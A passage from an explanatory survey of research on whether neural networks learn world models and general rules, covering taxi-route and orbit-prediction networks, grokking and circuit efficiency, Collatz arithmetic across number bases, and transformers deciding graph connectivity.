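In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn a street map from directions alone. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example consisted of a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, given as compass directions.

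Three networks each learned from a different kind of route between real pick-up and drop-off points or random ones: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of points.

A model's ability to give legal next turns can be weak evidence that it has learned a street map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Most positions allow the same seven moves, so you'd have to look many moves ahead to tell them apart.

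Their tests therefore look at whole continuations. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both, so the network fails if it accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different situations, using continuations that are possible in only one of them. Recall is the share of these differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences in its output that are real.

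| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intersection, read by a linear probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
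| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The last three rows come from the detour test. While the network was giving directions, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced its turn with a randomly chosen legal turn that kept the destination within reach.

In the 1% row, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. The shortest-path examples average about 38 turns, so only about 1 − 0.99<sup>38</sup> = 32% of routes would have had any turn replaced. This is a rough calculation from the size of the training set, not a result in the paper, but it suggests that a single wrong turn was usually enough to make the network fail.

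The same contrast appeared in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfect games even when the researchers replaced its moves. A network trained on championship games failed both tests and produced invalid games as soon as the researchers interfered, although the two networks had looked similar on the older tests.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's directions. Their program added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

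### A good map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and concluded instead that it contains a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the running state whether the taxi was there. To test for streets, they inserted the representation of an intersection, fed the network a turn, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

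The network uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi's encoded position next to the destination, the network's next turn usually led there in at least one of the situations they tried. The network also has what they call a goal compass, which represents the destination's direction. Without the compass, its turns remained legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

They argue that the failures come from the network losing track of the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its running state, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, noise can make another intersection's signal stronger, and the network may output a turn that exists only at that other intersection. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions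 made up only 0.1% of the training data, compared with 5.4% of the test used to draw the map. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the noise made illegal turns much less likely.

This account also changes how to interpret the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair leading to the same place, and 94 pairs failed the test. In every pair, the network had placed both routes at the correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the long continuation. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

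The evidence for an internal map is good, and a network can have one even if the map drawn from its outputs is bad. But Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which had done best on the earlier tests, so their findings don't explain why the networks trained on shortest paths failed after so few detours. The random-walk network also doesn't navigate by a general procedure, since it becomes unreliable on long trips even though it represents the city's streets correctly.

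Changing the training task can help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map drawn from its routes was more consistent, and the network gave identical continuations for 71% of pairs of routes to the same place. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once improved compression and made routes more robust to detours in a test that replaced 1% of turns.

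### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also applies to problems that don't involve planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law as well.

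They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new solar systems. They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force from the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

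The network's predictions on the new task were poor for our own solar system. A few examples should have been enough to teach it the task if it had been using forces to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies.

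| Galaxy | Best-matching formula for the network's predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\dfrac{r\,\big(1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))\big)}{1+m_2 r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas don't include the distance. The program had to return some formula, and when predictions follow no simple law, it can return a different one for each sample, so the five formulas don't mean that the network contains five laws of gravity. The method does work when there is a law to find. When the program was applied to a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it returned Newton's law in all five samples.

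Light and heavy planets follow nearly the same orbit around a star, so a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, and no network could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two known forces from each test system in the training data, so the network had only the distance left to account for.

Othello offers a possible explanation. After further training to output the whole board, a network often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal next moves, which was its original training task. Similarly, the taxi network represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. If it confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal, and then a test of next turns won't reveal the error.

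### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network began training with no information about which bins were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't calculate distances or forces.

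Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also simplified the problem to one planet moving around a fixed sun. The networks then predicted orbits well, but what they represented internally depended on how many past positions they were given.

With 100 past positions, linear probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the result was reversed: about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to predict the next one if you know the acceleration $a$, which gravity determines from the current position:

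$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{previous}} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

An ellipse can't be fitted well to two noisy positions, so calculating the force was a better option for the network given only two. The network given 100 positions still made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out the noise.

This shows that a transformer can represent forces without anyone building Newton's law into it. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not train the network on a new task, so we don't know whether it would pass the test that the earlier one failed. Fitting an ellipse is a sound general method for one planet around one sun, so the ellipse network isn't a bag of heuristics. The method would give wrong predictions if a second star came near, but the training data didn't require the network to handle that.

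### Are heuristics all there is?

The Othello and arithmetic findings led to a debate on an AI safety forum in 2024. One researcher proposed that all of a neural network's computation consists of heuristics, meaning simple functions learned from the training data, and that more capable models just learn more of them and combine them in new ways. Under this proposal, language models could still plan or search, because a large enough set of heuristics could do both, with the results of one layer feeding into the next.

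Critics replied that this makes the hypothesis impossible to refute, because any program breaks down into simple steps. Each logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but that tells you very little about what the computer is doing. The author largely accepted this and pointed to a narrower, refutable claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics researchers find.

The two sides also disagreed about evidence from ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. Language models are unusually good at a shift of 13, the most common one online, which suggests memorized rules. But they also do better with small shifts than with large ones, as if they were moving through the alphabet one letter at a time and sometimes making a mistake. One critic took this as evidence of a general procedure. The author answered that a heuristic for moving one letter, applied several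 times, would give the same result.

Much of this dispute is about words. A heuristic that a network applies repeatedly, in the right order, is part of a procedure, whereas a "bag of heuristics" means separate votes that the network adds up.

Another commenter suggested a more useful test, based on electronic circuits that add numbers. Such a circuit also looks like a mass of small local checks, and each one handles numbers of only one size. Together they count as an algorithm because one short description tells you how to build the circuit for any size. By this standard, finding local rules in OthelloGPT doesn't settle whether it learned an algorithm. Nobody has shown whether one short description generates the rules for every square and direction, or whether each rule arose separately by chance in training.

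Tests of behaviour can be informative without settling that question. In their study of taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. Testing only the puzzles with a single solution would have missed this inconsistency, just as checking only whether turns were legal would have missed the effect of detours on the taxi routes. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

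## When computing the rule becomes cheaper than memorizing

A network can replace one solution with another while it trains. Some small networks first memorize their training examples and get nearly every unseen problem wrong. Much later, with training accuracy still at 100%, they start solving the unseen problems too. Researchers call this grokking, and it lets them study why a network switches from memorizing to computing the rule.

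### Filling in the rest of a table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the first report in *Grokking*. They trained a network on some of the entries in a table, similar to a multiplication table, and tested it on the rest. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, so the input contains no digits and no information that 5 comes after 4.

In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and approached 100% only around step 1,000,000.

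Networks took longer to generalize when they trained on less of the table. On a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries in the training set, each percentage point removed made the typical time to generalize 40% to 50% longer. With much larger training sets, accuracy rose on seen and unseen entries together, so the delay between memorizing and generalizing mostly disappeared. With weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero, networks needed less than half as many examples as with most other changes to training. On the table for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network only memorized in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

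### Three phases of learning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that the network learns the rule gradually, even though test accuracy makes the change look sudden. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. The finished network used the Clock method, with five circles.

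Once they knew this, they could go back through training and measure how much the network relied on those five circles. In one test, they kept only the circles' contribution to the logits. In the other, they removed that contribution and kept everything else. They found three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training set:

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network fitted the training examples without using the circles |
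| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Its answers to the training examples came to depend on the circles, but it still failed on unseen pairs |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded and the network became right on unseen pairs |

So the network had built the general method well before its test accuracy rose. Until the cleanup, the memorized part was still adding wrong answers on unseen pairs. A network can therefore score low on new problems even when it has learned a working rule. It can also score high on familiar problems by memorizing the answers, without having learned a rule.

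Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive these measurements from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. This means researchers have to know what the network will learn before they can track its progress. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the change would come.

The weights shrank during circuit formation and shrank faster during cleanup, which suggested that weight decay was driving the change. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to learn to add unseen pairs, and without any regularization they never learned to.

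### Why a rule can cost less than a list

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why weight decay would have this effect. Training with weight decay tries to make this total as small as possible:

$$\text{total} = \text{average of } \big(-\log P(\text{right answer})\big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weight decay.

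The first term keeps falling as the network grows more confident, even after it gets every training example right, so training keeps raising the logits of the right answers. Larger logits usually take larger weights, which increase the second term. Training settles where raising the logits further would add as much to the second term as it would take off the first.

Suppose a network contains two circuits (groups of weights that each carry out one computation), and both answer every training example correctly. One memorizes the training answers and the other computes the rule. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training can reduce the weight penalty without making the network less confident by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout, but accuracy on unseen examples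 rises if the circuit that computes the rule is the more efficient one.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit has to store something for each example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. But a circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer to any new example without larger weights.

Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, each memorized example adds 2 to the sum of squared weights, while computing the rule adds 3,000 in total (both numbers are made up).

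| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Memorizing |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Equal |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | The rule |

The costs are equal when $2D = 3{,}000$, so the critical dataset size is $D = 1{,}500$. The real relationship need not be linear, but the two costs will still cross as long as memorizing starts out cheaper than the rule and eventually costs more.

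Stronger weight decay doesn't move the crossing. It multiplies both penalties by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \times 2D = \frac{\alpha}{2} \times 3{,}000$$

This explains which solution a network ends up with, but not why it gets there late. The delay also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorizes. Varma and colleagues tested this by simulating two ready-made circuits, one that memorizes and one that computes the rule, whose strengths could change. The simulation reproduced grokking when the rule circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When the rule circuit was less efficient, it never took over, and when both circuits developed at the same speed, there was no delay.

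### Making a network forget the rule

Varma and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on real networks learning addition modulo 113. They first measured how large the weights had to be to produce a given logit by memorizing and by computing the rule. To get networks that could only memorize, they trained some on random answers. To get networks that computed the rule, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the circles. As predicted, the memorizing networks needed larger weights when they had more examples, and the others did not. However, the required size varied a great deal with the random starting weights, and some memorizing circuits needed smaller weights than circuits that computed the rule.

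Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They trained networks on the whole table until the networks got everything right, then continued training them on a small part of it. Nothing in the smaller set contradicted the rule, and the networks already answered all of it correctly. Yet when the set was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. Accuracy dropped sharply around a particular dataset size, which was almost exactly the same for every strength of weight decay. They also saw ungrokking on other tasks.

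Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might keep both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. In at least six, accuracy on unseen pairs improved late and only partially, for example to 83%. This is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory allowed this outcome but did not require it.

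The critical size is also less definite than the derivation suggests. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70% accuracy, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Networks apparently need less data to retain a rule than to learn it. Varma and colleagues themselves call the idea of a single critical size oversimplified.

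They also point out that the account needs a clear gap between a rule that uses few of the network's resources and memorization that uses many, with no solution in between. A language model doing arithmetic may have no such gap. One heuristic neuron can help with thousands of sums, so a bag of heuristics might need far fewer resources than a lookup table.

### Do the weights have to shrink?

The best-known run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that ordinary training also somewhat favours efficient circuits. Later researchers have asked whether the size of the weights matters at all.

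Weights usually shrink between memorization and generalization. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found this in all 14 runs that had a delay between the two, with weights at generalization typically 0.42 times their size at memorization. But this doesn't show that the shrinking causes the improvement.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced many failures to find the rule without weight decay to rounding errors. Once a network has memorized its examples, it can reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. Computers commonly store numbers with about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the right answer's logit exceeds the others by about 16, its calculated probability becomes exactly 1. The example then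 no longer pushes up the right answer's logit, and learning can stop before the network finds the rule.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the formula that converts logits into probabilities with one that avoids this problem. The networks then learned the rule without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. In another experiment, the researchers blocked the part of each update that only scaled up the logits, and the delay disappeared. If this explanation is right, weight decay helps partly because it keeps the logits from growing so large that training stalls.

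Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that the key factor is the size of each update relative to the weights. Small weights help because the same update then changes them proportionally more. When they kept the weights at a roughly constant size and used large enough updates, networks learned addition modulo 117 quickly and consistently. With added layers that rescale the network's internal values, this worked only when they also applied weight decay to those layers' scale settings.

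Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the overall size of the weights at different levels throughout training. The networks eventually learned the rule at each level tested, but larger weights made them slower:

$$T \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

Here $T$ is the time to generalize and $\rho$ is the size of the weights relative to their size when an unrestricted network generalizes. Keeping the weights 10% larger roughly doubles $T$, since $e^{0.75} \approx 2.1$. A network could therefore seem unable to learn the rule if its training stopped too early. The exponent was about twice as large in a network with attention, and the relationship changed in a network with rescaling layers.

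The delay also depends on the size of the network. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers on modular division and found that small ones learned the rule immediately, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set. Larger networks memorize faster, and the delay began to appear consistently at roughly the size where memorizing random answers became quicker than learning the rule. This fits what Varma and colleagues say about speed, and it shows that a network doesn't have to memorize before it learns the rule.

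A network has also learned a rule from less data than the supposed minimum. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a network on 20% of the table for a modulus of 107. It failed with ordinary training, but succeeded when it also learned to imitate the outputs of a teacher network that had already mastered a modulus of 113. It did so without weight decay, and its weights grew. The teacher had seen 35% of its own table, so the student had help beyond its own examples. The minimum amount of data evidently depends on what else the training provides.

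Together, these experiments count against the idea that a network can generalize only if its weights shrink. But ungrokking is still the best evidence that the number of examples affects which solution a network keeps under weight decay. Weight decay may also help a network keep what it has learned. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without it for about 10 million steps lost their ability to generalize, although the training set had not changed.

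### How many Collatz examples each base needs

The amount of data a network needs also depends on how the numbers are written. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to perform a single step of the Collatz sequence, rather than several at once as Charton and Narayanan's networks did. In this version, an odd number $n$ becomes $3n+1$, and halving is a separate step. The numbers ranged from 1 to 200,000, and each network read and wrote them in one of six bases.

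Halving is equally simple in all six, because each digit of the answer depends on only two neighbouring digits. The difference lies in $3n+1$. Working from right to left, each digit $d$ receives a carry $c$ of 0, 1 or 2 and passes on

$$c' = \left\lfloor \frac{3d+c}{b} \right\rfloor$$

where $b$ is the base. The 1 in $3n+1$ enters as the first carry.

In base 6, the incoming carry $c$ never affects the outgoing one. The outgoing carry increases only when $3d+c$ reaches 6 or 12. Since $3d$ is a multiple of 3, whenever it is below 6 or 12 it is at least 3 short, and a carry of 1 or 2 can't close the gap. In base 8, the incoming carry sometimes matters. For the digit 5, $3d+c$ is 15, 16 or 17, so the outgoing carry is 1 if the incoming carry is 0, and 2 if it is 1 or 2.

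As a result, a change in the last digit can travel much further in base 8. Take 169 and 173, which differ only in their last digit in both bases:

| | 169 | 3 × 169 + 1 | 173 | 3 × 173 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 6 | 441 | 2204 | 445 | 2224 |
| Base 8 | 251 | 774 | 255 | 1010 |

In base 6 only one digit of the answer changes, and in base 8 they all do.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez summarized this with a carry measure. For each incoming carry $c$, let $P_c$ be the distribution of the outgoing carry when the digit is random. The measure is the largest distance between two of these distributions:

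$$\eta_1(b) = \max_{c,\,c'} \tfrac12 \sum_j \big|P_c(j) - P_{c'}(j)\big|$$

In base 8, when the incoming carry is 0, three of the eight digits pass on a carry of 0, three pass on 1 and two pass on 2. When the incoming carry is 2, the counts are two, three and three. The distance between these distributions is ½(1/8 + 0 + 1/8) = 1/8. The measure is zero for any base divisible by 3 and $1/b$ for the other bases $b$ in the study.

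Before training any networks for this comparison, she wrote down what she expected. If the carry measure mattered, networks should need fewer examples in base 6 than in bases 8 and 16, and fewer in base 12 than in base 16. If the length of the numbers mattered instead, they should need more in base 6 than in bases 8 and 16, and about the same number in bases 12 and 16. The table shows how many different integers a network needed to get 90% of unseen ones right within 30,000 steps.

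| Base | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 | Integers needed, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

All three comparisons matched the carry measure's predictions. Networks needed about 15 times as many training integers in base 8 as in base 6. The base-6 networks trained on 500 integers, 0.25% of the range, got more than 96% of unseen numbers right, so they can't have been relying on memorized answers.

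To test whether base 6 had another advantage, Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced $3n+1$ with $5n+1$, which makes the carry measure zero for bases divisible by 5. Base 10 then needed fewer than 500 integers, while base 6 needed about 10,000. This is strong evidence that the advantage comes from how carries work in a particular calculation.

The measure only partly explains how many integers a network needs. It is zero for bases 6, 12 and 24, yet base 24 needed five times as many integers as base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that the number needed for these three bases rises with the number of different digits a network has to learn. Among the other bases, the measure rises eightfold from base 16 to base 2, but the number of integers needed rises by only about a third.

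In bases 8 and 16, networks with slightly too few examples made more mistakes when a number contained a long run of digits that could pass a carry along. Cascading carries, which also cause language models to make mistakes on long sums, seem to make a rule harder to learn as well as harder to apply. With enough examples, networks in every base reached almost perfect accuracy.

The results are consistent with a critical dataset size, and all the networks she compared in bases 6 and 8 fitted their training sets within 1,500 steps. But she did not measure how efficient the circuits were. Some networks counted as failures might have learned the rule after step 30,000, so the thresholds depend on both what a network can learn from its examples and how quickly it learns.

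### What an untrained network already contains

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also used these networks to check what linear probes reveal. Her transformers had an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the answer. She trained probes on the encoder of a base-8 network, on an encoder with random weights, and on the raw input digits.

| Source of the probe's input | Remainder of $n$ divided by 16 | Carry from the last digit | First digit of the answer |
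|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Random encoder | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Encoder after 2,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Encoder after 160,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The probes recovered the first two quantities, the remainders after division by 8 and 16, perfectly even from a random, untrained encoder. The last digit of a base-8 number is its remainder when divided by 8, and adding the lowest bit of the digit before it gives the remainder for 16, so any encoder that preserves the digits will pass both tests. Only the first digit of the answer, which can depend on many input digits, distinguished the trained encoder from the random one.

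A different experiment gave better evidence that the encoder had learned something useful. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder that had trained for a long time on 1,000 integers and trained a new decoder on top of it, again with 1,000 integers. The new decoder got 96% of unseen numbers right, compared with 27% for a decoder on a random encoder and 37% for a whole network trained from scratch. With 50,000 integers, a decoder on the random encoder did as well as one on the trained encoder, which suggests that the features learned during the long delay had been making up for missing data.

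### When more examples slow learning down

Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found a task that networks learn in the fewest training steps from an intermediate number of examples. A larger training set therefore doesn't always help, even if each added example makes memorizing harder.

The task comes from comparing strands of DNA. Given two strings of five letters, a network has to fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores, in which each entry depends on three earlier ones:

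$$M_{i,j} = \max\{M_{i-1,j-1} + s,\; M_{i-1,j} - 5,\; M_{i,j-1} - 5\}$$

The value of $s$ is 5 if the two letters match and −4 if they don't. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is. With few examples, the networks did not generalize. As the training set grew, they learned faster up to a point, then needed more and more steps. Three-digit multiplication showed no such slowdown when the network output the product directly.

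To see how much the network was memorizing, So and colleagues attached four random bits to each answer, which it could only memorize. With small training sets, the network learned the tables and the random bits at about the same pace. With large ones, it learned the tables first, although they were much longer, and took longer to memorize the bits. Learning part of the rule was therefore helping the network fit its training examples before it had finished memorizing anything.

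The slowdown may occur because larger samples weaken a heuristic that the network starts from. So and colleagues studied the slowdown in a simpler task called Rule 90, where a row of cells changes step by step. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the cells are random, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result. In a small sample, however, chance imbalances make one neighbour slightly informative, which gives the network a weak heuristic. Larger samples are more balanced, so one neighbour tells the network less about the result.

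They tested this by deliberately creating an imbalance, with rows of 20 cells containing 13 to 15 ones. If a row has 14 ones and a cell's left neighbour is 1, its right neighbour is also 1 with probability 13/19, so guessing 0 is right 68% of the time. With large training sets, networks trained on these rows learned the rule in far fewer steps, even though the test used ordinary random rows. In this case, a heuristic that is wrong in general helped the network learn the rule.

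The explanation is still a guess for the DNA task, because So and colleagues did not measure such hints there. They also measured only how many steps the networks took to learn, and learning faster from a smaller training set doesn't necessarily lead to a better final solution.

### Unseen problems of the same size

None of these experiments shows that a network which has learned a rule can apply it to larger problems. Power, Nanda, Varma and their colleagues trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. The Collatz networks were tested on new integers from the same range as in training, up to 200,000, and the DNA strings always had five letters.

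The Collatz networks learn a separate vector for each position in the input. In base 6, the training numbers have at most seven digits, so an eighth digit would use a vector that training had never adjusted. Adding a leading zero to each number made Shintani's small networks fail on sums they otherwise got right. The base-6 network needed only 400 examples, but this is not evidence that it would work on longer numbers.

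The efficiency argument gives no reason to expect a network to learn a rule that works beyond its training examples. Weight decay favours the solution that fits those examples with the smallest weights, and a circuit that handles up to seven digits may need weights no larger than one that handles any number. The same may be true of a shortcut. For the pupil who never saw a carry, more carry-free sums would mean more to memorize, but a rule that ignores carries would stay just as simple.

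Sums with carries would change that. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that extending the pupil's rule to handle carries takes 400 more units of capacity and that memorizing one exception takes 2. If the training set has 50 sums with carries, memorizing them takes only 100 units, so it still takes less capacity than learning to carry. Learning to carry takes less only when there are more than 200 such sums, however many carry-free sums the set contains.

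## How the mix of training examples selects a rule or a shortcut

The kinds of examples a network sees can matter as much as the number, because some kinds reinforce a shortcut and others discourage it. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for networks that decide which points in a graph are connected, where both the right procedure and the shortcut are short formulas.

### Deciding which nodes are connected

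A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Two nodes are connected if you can get from one to the other along the edges in any number of steps. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave small transformers a table of a graph's edges and had them fill in a second table showing which pairs of nodes are connected. An answer counted as correct only if every entry was right.

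Each training graph had 20 nodes, and each of the 190 possible edges was included at random with probability 0.08, which gives a node about 1.5 neighbours on average. A two-layer transformer was trained on a billion of these graphs, each used only once. It then got nearly every new random graph completely right. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than 10<sup>57</sup> possible graphs on 20 nodes.

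The same network's accuracy fell to nearly zero on two kinds of graph that most people would find easy. One consists of two separate ten-node chains. The other consists of two separate ten-node cliques, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Ye and colleagues tried many training settings and added layers, but none of the resulting networks passed these tests.

Graphs like these were almost absent from training. By a rough calculation not in the paper, about three of the billion training graphs would be a pair of ten-node chains, and none would be a pair of cliques.

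### How far each layer can reach

A two-layer network might be too shallow for long chains. To find out, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified design called the Disentangled Transformer. It has attention but no MLP neurons, and each layer appends its output to the running state instead of adding the two together, so every number can be traced to its source.

The network receives the graph as a matrix $A$, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, or if $i$ and $j$ are the same node. The entry for $i$ and $j$ in $A^k$ is the number of ways to get from $i$ to $j$ in $k$ moves, where staying put counts as a move. This number is above zero exactly when the two nodes are at most $k$ edges apart, so a high enough power of $A$ solves the whole task.

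The running state starts as $h = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A layer with weights $W$ then computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\big(h\,W\,h^{T}\big)\,h$$

for a graph of $n$ nodes. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula multiplies the state by itself three times over, so if the state contains $A^m$ and $W$ is the identity matrix, the output contains $A^m \cdot A^m \cdot A^m = A^{3m}$. Each layer triples the distance the network can cover. One layer reaches nodes 3 edges apart, two layers reach 9, three reach 27, and $L$ layers reach $3^L$.

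Ye and colleagues proved that no choice of non-negative weights does better. On a large enough set of nodes, there is a graph with a distance of $3^L + 1$ that the network gets wrong. The proof has two cases. If some layer links two unconnected nodes in some graph, you can build a new graph that keeps whatever caused the false link and has a chain of $3^L + 1$ edges elsewhere, and the network gets this graph wrong too. If no layer makes a false link, information spreads at most three times as far with each layer, so the network misses the connection between the two ends of such a chain.

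They call $3^L$ the network's capacity. Trained networks matched it closely, even though their weights weren't constrained to be non-negative. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart, but neither was reliable at longer distances. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9 edges.

The ends of a ten-node chain are 9 edges apart, so two layers are enough for the graphs the first network failed on. The network could have represented the right procedure, but it learned something else during training.

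Repeatedly multiplying a matrix by itself is a general algorithm because it works on a graph of any size, given enough multiplications. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of these multiplications, though one that repeats a layer can do more.

### Two channels in the weights

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them should renumber the answer and change nothing else. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer behaves this way and has non-negative weights, its weights must have the form

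$$W = P \otimes I + Q \otimes J$$

Here $J$ is a matrix of ones, and $P$ and $Q$ are small tables of numbers. The symbol $\otimes$ means that each number in the small table multiplies a full copy of $I$ or $J$. For a one-layer network on eight nodes, this reduces the number of separate weights from 256 to eight.

The two terms do different jobs, which you can see by placing $I$ and $J$ between two copies of the graph's matrix:

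$$(A\,I\,A)_{ij} = (A^2)_{ij}, \qquad (A\,J\,A)_{ij} = d_i\,d_j$$

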